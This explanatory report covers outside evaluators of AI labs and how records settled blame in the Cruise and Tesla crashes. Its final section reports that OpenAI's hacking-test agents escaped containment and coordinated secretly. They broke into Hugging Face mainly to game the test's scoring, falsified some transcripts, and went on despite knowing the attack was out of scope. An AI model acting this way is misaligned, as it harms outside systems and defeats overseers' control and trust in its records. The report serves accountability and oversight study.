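On the same day, METR published a review that shows more clearly what outside evaluators gain from internal access. In August, Anthropic had said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, where, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

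The public sentence was defensible, much as the loan model's advertised error rate of "under 5%" was still true at 4.8%. But anyone who read only that sentence would have assumed a comfortable margin. An outside tester with access only to the finished model could not have learned the actual margin, because the tester could not tell from the model's answers how quickly its developer was working.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its own early warning threshold by then. Companies set such thresholds so that they take precautions before a danger arrives. A company that alone decides whether it has crossed one has a reason to find that it hasn't, so METR's second opinion is useful even though it is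 uncertain.

### Is METR a real check on Anthropic?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered this question with an unqualified no in September 2026, a month before Anthropic published its terms. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

The first charge rests on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw, and suspects that METR could not meet that standard.

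METR has said publicly that one Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion and that another might have missed that a threshold had been crossed. A reviewer captured by Anthropic would probably have been kinder. But METR agreed in both cases that the risk was low, which is the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic's business. That judgement may well have been right, but a sceptic would find it easier to trust if a second group, with no friends at Anthropic, had seen the same evidence and agreed.

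There may not be many outside groups with both the skills and the independence to evaluate frontier models. People who understand the models well enough have often worked at the companies that build them or know people who work there. A strict rule against social ties would make evaluators more independent but could leave very few people with the necessary skills. It would be more practical to keep evaluators off reviews that involve a partner, close friend or recent employer.

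The staffing figures support Gyges. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about six months of one person's work, all spent on a single question. Six permanent evaluators can do much more, but they still have to choose which meetings to attend and which training runs to examine. METR's new funding should let it hire, but it will not immediately increase the number of experienced evaluators, and OpenAI and others want to hire them too.

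The objection that outside evaluators lack authority is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. METR can inspect, advise and publish, but it cannot stop a release or fine anyone. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, although the access it gave exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer.

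METR said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The October terms give it more leverage, since Anthropic cannot block a critical report. Bad publicity can be a real sanction for a company that markets itself on safety, but only while customers, journalists or lawmakers pay attention, whereas a bank supervisor's power does not depend on public attention.

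### The complaints about OpenAI's pilots

Critics of OpenAI mostly accept that it chose good assessors. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but says they do not meet Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. This looks to him like a retreat from the pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

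NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes limits on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the internal chat system, Slack. Apollo's team may speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they have to involve the company before discussing anything substantive.

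This last rule could discourage the people an assessor most needs to hear from. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem is unlikely to want the company told before she explains it to the assessor. Von Arx says that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Reading Slack helps in the same way, because assessors can only ask for documents they suspect exist, and colleagues' conversations can suggest what to look for.

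OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and seek formal statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI also has a security problem, because every extra person with access is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. METR now works inside two competitors, and each must trust it not to pass ideas to the other.

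These are good reasons to screen assessors carefully and make them work on company computers, but weaker reasons to control which employees a screened assessor may talk to. A company worried about trade secrets could let assessors speak to anyone and then check their report for secrets before it is released. OpenAI already has the right to review reports for this purpose.

Apollo Research has been open about these limits. It calls its right to explain the conditions of its work essential to the pilot, and each of its two reports will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will also document its conditions, using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers of these reports should check which requests were refused before reading the conclusions, because a clean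 result means much less if OpenAI declined the most important ones.

### What the evaluators' records could prove

These arrangements also create evidence about who knew what. Once Transluce's complete report reaches the Safety and Security Committee, its members can't later claim they weren't told about a problem described in it. Transluce's list of refused requests would show which questions OpenAI chose not to answer. An attestation puts the company on record about a fact that might otherwise depend on engineers' conflicting memories.

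An injured person might have trouble obtaining the most useful parts of these reports. If an internal-only model caused the harm, Transluce's public report would not mention that model, and the claimant would have to persuade a court to order disclosure of the committee's copy. METR's November assessment would at least let the claimant know which evidence Anthropic had removed and ask for it by description.

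The evaluators' own responsibility is less clear. French courts held TÜV liable for missing an obvious gap in PIP's records, but EU law had given TÜV a formal task, and PIP could not sell implants without a certificate from TÜV. No law requires an embedded evaluator to approve a model before its release. An unpaid nonprofit that publishes its doubts and the limits of its access would have a much better defence than TÜV had. The developer would have had the same information and the power to act on it, so it would find it harder to blame the evaluator.

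## How records settled responsibility for the Cruise and Tesla crashes

No court has yet used an embedded evaluator's findings to decide who is responsible for an injury. Courts and regulators know more about cars that drive themselves or help the driver, because these cars record what they detect and do. Two crashes, one in San Francisco in 2023 and one in Florida in 2019, left detailed records. In both cases, the company got into trouble over both its car's behavior and its handling of the records.

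### The crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

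Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. According to Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*, Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

The records showed that the Cruise car's collision with the woman and its dragging of her were separate events, which a witness might have taken for one. The hit-and-run driver set off the sequence, and Cruise maintains that its car could not have avoided hitting her. But the car dragged her because of its own mistake, with no other driver involved. A court dividing responsibility for her injuries would need to know which event caused each one. The car's data could establish the order of events, but a doctor would have to match the injuries to them.

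Cruise had remote staff who could assist its cars, but Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw that evening, so it is hard to say whether a person could have stopped the car from moving again.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, in a video call. They did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to cover events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report, even when it filed another ten days after the crash.

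Electrek (2024) reports that Cruise said it had also tried to send California's regulators the full 45-second video, but that "internet connectivity issues" had cut it short. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

| Authority | Action | Main concern |
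|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended the driverless permit, October 2023 | Safety of the cars, and failure to disclose the dragging |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Considered a fine of up to $1.5 million; Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024 | Alleged cover-up |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty, September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024 | False report to NHTSA |

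Fortune (2024) gives the figures for the utilities commission, and *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (The Verge) gives the NHTSA penalty. The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads. But every fine in the table concerned what the company had told officials, and none required anyone to decide how much of the woman's injury Cruise had caused.

The criminal case ended in a *deferred prosecution agreement*, under which prosecutors file a charge but can pursue it only if the company breaks the agreement's terms. For three years, Cruise has to cooperate with investigators, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually.

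The evidence for that charge was that Cruise had the video in the morning and that afternoon filed a report contradicting it, so the company could hardly claim not to have known about the dragging. The French courts had used much the same approach when they compared PIP's gel purchases with its production.

### The law firm's investigation

After the suspension, Cruise and GM commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators and the media. Rogerson (2024) reports in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* that the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 internal documents. In its 195-page report, published in January 2024, the firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also said that a company that shows officials a video still has a duty to tell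 them what happened.

Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deception by Cruise, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). Ten months later, Cruise admitted providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation.

These statements are hard but not impossible to reconcile. Cruise's staff tried to play the full video and sent it to NHTSA that day, which suggests they weren't trying to hide it. The criminal charge concerned the written report, and a company might intend to influence an investigation without intending to deceive anyone outright. Companies also sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial. But Cruise and GM chose the law firm and were its clients, and Cruise's later admission undercut the finding that suited them best.

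Prosecutors still gave Cruise credit for investigating thoroughly, publishing the findings and sharing some legally privileged documents. Workday, by contrast, successfully used privilege to keep its bias tests out of court. Publication was not entirely Cruise's decision. According to a Cruise filing, a judge at the utilities commission had ordered the company to attach the report to its settlement motion, so at least one regulator would have received it anyway.

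Luu, who published notes on the report, read five news stories about it and concluded that the writers of four had probably not read the report, even though it was public.

### Why this was not standing verification

Cruise called the report "third-party findings", and the investigators, from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, did come from outside the company. They had far more evidence than most auditors, including 88 interviews. METR held about fifteen for its autumn assessment of Anthropic. An investigator who knows that something has gone wrong also has a much better idea of what to look for.

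But the law firm started work only after the permit had been suspended, when the people it interviewed knew they could lose their jobs and perhaps be prosecuted. Its clients had defined the subject as one crash and its aftermath. The firm had no continuing role in checking whether Cruise's next crash report was accurate.

A standing verifier would have been most useful in the ten days after the Cruise crash. Someone with a right to see the car's data could have compared the first report with the video and asked for a correction before Cruise filed the second. This check would have taken perhaps an hour and required no understanding of the driving software. It might have spared Cruise the criminal charge and given NHTSA an accurate account sooner, though it would not have prevented the dragging.

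The annual reports under the agreement with prosecutors are a step in this direction, but Cruise writes them itself. Prosecutors can punish the company for failing to comply, which a voluntary evaluator cannot do, but they are less likely to notice an omission than an evaluator inside the company would be.

### The Autopilot crash in Florida

Cruise's car had no human driver. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver admitted he had not been watching the road, and a jury had to decide whether Tesla was also at fault.

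On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had turned on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention throughout. On that road Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

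According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), records and witnesses established before the trial that the car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and never used its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed a visual alert.

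The records also covered the months before the crash. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which the system issues when a driver keeps ignoring warnings to pay attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the final trip, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had recorded this misuse and had the information it needed to act, but it had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. This does not establish that anyone at Tesla had looked at McGee's record.

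Much of the evidence favoured Tesla. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking". He accepted that driving safely was his responsibility and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. According to the manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and similar roads, though the software let drivers use it on the road where he crashed. McGee had still expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

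### How much time there was

Both sides used the car's data to argue about the last few seconds. At 62 mph, a car travels about 91 feet per second, which can be used to convert the distances in the evidence into rough times.

| Event | Distance away | Time at 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver could see the junction | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Radar detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds |
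| The reconstructed video shows the car detecting a vehicle | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| The video shows it detecting a pedestrian | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

The first row helps Tesla, because 11 seconds is plenty of time to stop. The other rows are harder to interpret. At 62 mph, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 136 feet before braking, and a car braking hard on a dry road needs roughly another 160 feet to stop, which makes roughly 300 feet in total. A warning at 170 feet would have come too late for McGee to stop, though he might have slowed down. A warning at 350 feet could have been just early enough.

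The data could not settle whether the car should have given such a warning. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads like this one and done more to keep drivers attentive, and neither argument depended on the last few seconds before the crash.

### The missing snapshot

Much of this evidence was nearly lost. After a crash, a Tesla car compiles its camera and sensor data into a file called a *snapshot* and sends it to the company, which can use it to make an "augmented video" of what the car detected and how it planned to respond. When the plaintiffs requested this material in 2023, Tesla said it had never received a snapshot from McGee's car.

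*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car uploaded a snapshot of its data almost immediately after the crash. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him some data but told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

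The police still had the computers in 2024, and the plaintiffs obtained them that summer. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs were working with a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. He objected that starting the computer could trigger an update and destroy the evidence.

The two sides eventually agreed on a way for him to work from an exact copy. In October 2024, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he found the deleted data within minutes, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. He then used the data to make the augmented video that the plaintiffs had been requesting for more than a year.

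Without that confirmation, Tesla could still have maintained that the snapshot had never left the car. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. It said its staff had searched for the identification numbers it uses to index such files, found nothing and concluded that the car had not sent the snapshot.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused both requests in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), dated 14 April. She found that Tesla had been negligent but saw too little evidence that it had acted deliberately. The plaintiffs now had the data, with three months left before the trial, and she ordered Tesla to pay their costs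 of recovering and analysing it.

This was a reasonable result for these plaintiffs, but they were fortunate. The police had kept the computers for five years, nobody had overwritten the file, and the plaintiffs had found one of the few outsiders who could read it. If any of these things had been different, they would have gone to trial without the snapshot, and Bloom would have had no proof that Tesla had it.

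### What the jury made of it

Each side told the jury that the recovered video supported its case. Tesla said it showed that McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs pointed out that the car had planned a path straight through the Tahoe without warning him that the road was ending.

The argument over how Tesla had handled the data may have influenced the jury more than the video did. Tesla (2025) complained in its request for a new trial that three witnesses had testified only about its handling of the data. According to Tesla, Bloom decided after the evidence had been presented that the issue was irrelevant to *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. But she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt", meaning that Tesla had acted as if it knew its product was defective.

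That inference is weak because a company can lose a file on a good product as easily as on a bad one. It is also hard to reconcile with Bloom's finding that the failure was negligent. But the jury had to rely on Tesla's data, so it had some reason to ask how carefully the company had looked after it.

It is uncertain how much the dispute affected the verdict. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the press that the jury had understood the punitive damages to be about a cover-up. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact". But Cummings was not on the jury, and to get a new trial Tesla needs to show that the evidence swayed the jurors.

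### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025, the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for the death of Benavides Leon. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but the jury could still assign him part of the fault.

| | Loss | McGee's share (67%) | Tesla's share (33%) |
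|---|---|---|---|
| Angulo | $70 million | $46.90 million | $23.10 million |
| Death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
| Total | $129 million | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share of the damages, so for that share the plaintiffs can recover only what he agreed to pay in his settlement. In places where claimants can collect the whole sum from either party, Tesla could have owed $129 million before punitive damages.

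The figure of 33% was the jury's judgment and can't be calculated from the car's records. Another jury could have chosen 10% or 50% based on the same speed, warnings and strikeouts. Each percentage point was worth $1.29 million in compensation. The punitive award, which made up 82% of the total, depended on how badly the jury thought Tesla had behaved and was not a share of the loss.

Tesla disputes the punitive award on several grounds. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, which would be $387 million based on the full $129 million, so the $200 million award would be allowed. Tesla argues that the cap should be based on the $42.57 million it owes after the reduction for McGee's fault. It also argues that the US Constitution limits the award to no more than that amount, and that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case.

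| Treatment of punitive damages | Punitive award | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Jury's verdict | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None | $0 | $42.57 million |

Tesla's argument for the last row is serious. In 2025, a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case because the car had met industry and regulatory standards. A product can be defective even if its maker followed those standards, but Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct close to criminal recklessness.

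### The appeal

Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

Tesla has influential supporters, including the Chamber, which argues that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) asks how a court can punish Tesla so heavily when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. This objection is partly persuasive, but a manufacturer is still responsible for its own recklessness when the driver was also reckless. If the appeal court agrees with Tesla about the data dispute, it could order a new trial, and a second jury might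 divide the fault differently based on the same records.

### Who keeps the crash data

Investigators have long depended on carmakers for evidence. In 2018, federal crash investigators relied on Tesla for data about a fatal crash in California and on Uber for data about the death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Fortune (2018) reports that the investigators wanted a standard for recording such data and making it readily available. NHTSA replied that it was working on one with industry groups and would rely on voluntary guidance in the meantime.

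Outsiders may now find it harder to recover crash data. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access and that he could not recover the snapshot from a similar crash today. In a separate Florida case, a state judge penalised Tesla in 2025 over records it had failed to produce. According to Electrek, the court found that Tesla had thousands of pages of these records, which its own witness said were easy to find by clicking on links. These cases are a good reason not to rely on a defendant's search of its own files, though they do not establish that Tesla had a policy of hiding evidence.

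A company that holds the only copy of a record can delay or weaken a case without lying if it searches poorly. New EU rules let courts order defendants to disclose evidence, but an order does little if the company believes it has nothing to disclose. The AI Act requires logs, but it leaves them with the provider and the deployer.

One remedy would be for the car to send a second copy of the snapshot to a regulator or another neutral body after any serious crash. If carmakers objected that this would expose trade secrets or drivers' private data, the car could send only a hash of the file, with the time and a receipt from the company's server. The neutral body could not read the crash data, but it could prove that the file existed, that the company had received it and that nobody had altered the version later produced in court. In the Florida case, such a receipt would have shown within minutes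 of the crash that Tesla had the snapshot, although the company would still have had to find the file.

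## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. An *agent* is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents inside a closed test environment, but hundreds of them reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own tests until days later.

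Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but California has sued OpenAI over the attack. No court has ruled yet. Hugging Face had records of what happened on its own servers, but only OpenAI had records of what the agents did beforehand and why. Outsiders therefore depended on the company under suspicion for much of the evidence, as in the Tesla case.

### Who investigated

According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI (2026) posted a short account on 21 July and updated it eight days later. OpenAI was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the work. On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a separate report the same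 day.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Unlike METR, an attorney general can use a subpoena to compel a company to answer.

OpenAI's account of how it found out seems to have changed. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, the July post credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the agents' unusual activity. California says OpenAI now claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both could be true if the security team noticed something odd without realising that the agents were attacking anyone. But the newer account suggests that OpenAI's monitoring failed, contrary to what the July post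 suggested. It also shows a limit of incident-reporting laws such as Illinois's, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood, conducted METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had agreed to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

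The extra visits gave METR much better evidence. At first, it had about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, it had about 1,300, chosen by a simpler and broader search, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR estimates that it ended up with records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

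Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model, a conflict of interest that few human investigators would accept in an assistant. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

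The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of them, apparently as small experiments. METR saw no sign of larger-scale tampering but could not rule it out.

OpenAI let METR describe the scope and terms of the work, but could remove any other non-public information. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but such pressure is a real weakness of investigations that depend on an invitation.

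### The agents' motives

METR found that about 1,200 agents had worked out a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the hacking test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. Early coverage, including a report in The Decoder, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions.

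The evidence for this is the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
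| Helping other agents | 21 |

Scoring was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The figures are good enough to correct the first news reports, but too imprecise for the difference between 89 and 97 to mean much.

The agents' task was often impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the test's target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, which was not intended. The agents broke into a real company partly to get around a check for cheating that they expected in the scoring system, but OpenAI had not included one.

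Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few expressed ethical doubts. One refused to take part. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. In its search, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

### What METR could not settle

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six concerned the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. None of the questions covered what anyone at OpenAI had known or decided.

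The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. METR could not examine the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. It also could not experiment on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated that model and said its own researchers could not use it either.

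Some of these limits were reasonable for a six-day visit, and OpenAI did not have to invite anyone. But the limits excluded most of what a court would need to assign responsibility. OpenAI's technical report describes planned changes to its security, monitoring, training and incident response. METR's investigators had not seen that report before publication, and Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that confirming its claims was not part of their job. The public therefore has an outside account of the agents' actions but relies mostly on OpenAI for information about the company's own conduct.

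In July, METR had called for independent investigations of serious incidents that would cover both the agents' motives and how training and use had produced them. Its own investigation covered only the motives.

### Why a test before release would have missed it

METR's report supports Apollo Research's argument that no test of a finished model could have caught this problem. OpenAI has said that agents communicated in unauthorised ways during training from May onwards. The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release check would never have taken place. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking for the evaluation. An auditor who tested the version that customers use would have learned little about how the model behaved without those filters.

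The number of agents also mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands at once, some of which ran for days, and together they did things that METR doubts a single agent could have done. An evaluator who tested one agent for an afternoon would not have seen this, but might still have learned that a model tends to cheat when its task is impossible, which would have been a useful warning.

Apollo Research proposes that outsiders review training runs, examine sensitive internal records and publish only their conclusion. It concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders can. But the reviewers would add expertise in detecting models that pursue hidden aims, which is a different skill from building models. A review in May or June might have found the unauthorised communication while it was still an internal problem.

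### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on a state law that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and another that lets public authorities act against a *public nuisance*, something that harms or endangers the public at large. Polluting factories are the traditional example. California argues that the way OpenAI tests its models endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

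In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones and pay civil penalties. The court could grant all of this without dividing the blame for the break-in. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to be compensated.

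California makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet proved them. Outside sources support some of the allegations more than others.

| California's allegation | Other evidence so far |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removed protections from models during testing | METR confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking filters were off |
| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks | OpenAI had investigated a related problem days earlier |
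| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California says OpenAI admitted this to the Attorney General's office |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | No outside finding, since METR did not examine safeguards |
| OpenAI misled the public about its precautions | No court finding |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively |

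Some of the best evidence on the first point comes from OpenAI's own technical report, where the company states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore had such safeguards and chose not to apply them to these tests. It had a legitimate reason to turn off some of them, because filters that block hacking would make it impossible to measure how well a model can hack. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI had no separate system to watch for agents leaving the test environment.

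OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. The complaint may be fair, but if every major lab had identified the problem before July, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

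### Was the attack foreseeable?

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The claim will depend heavily on what OpenAI knew on 7 July, when it approved restarting its experiments.

This timeline comes from METR's report, which relies on OpenAI's statements for much of it. On 26 June, agents gained full control of an internal software system. On 4 July, their heavy use of that system caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations, worked on the fault that had given the agents control, and replaced the affected system. The hacking tests began after the restart, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

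This is fairly strong evidence for California, since OpenAI knew that its agents had exceeded their permissions only days before it launched tens of thousands more. OpenAI's best reply is that it had stopped, investigated and repaired what it found. The restart may have been reasonable if its staff believed they were dealing with one software fault, but it would be much harder to defend if they also knew that the agents had been coordinating. A signed record of the restart, naming the approver and listing any open objections, could settle much of this.

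The more than 80 incidents also need dates, because only those before 7 July could have warned OpenAI. Later incidents still help California's nuisance claim, which is about whether OpenAI's testing continues to endanger the public. Bonta has treated the number of incidents as evidence of a wider problem, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal).

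### How responsibility might divide

Under Porter and colleagues' test, many people helped cause the break-in. OpenAI trained the models, chose the test, turned off the filters and ran the environment. ExploitGym included impossible tasks. Someone had left working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. The agents also broke into, and then operated from, a computing environment that an outside customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. METR says the agents did not compromise Modal's own infrastructure.

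Far fewer of these people had a duty to prevent the attack. People who write a test can expect its users to keep hacking agents contained. They might bear some responsibility if they had promised that every task was possible, but a flawed task would not normally make them liable for a break-in. Modal's customer was also a victim, though it might have to explain its security if its environment was easy to enter.

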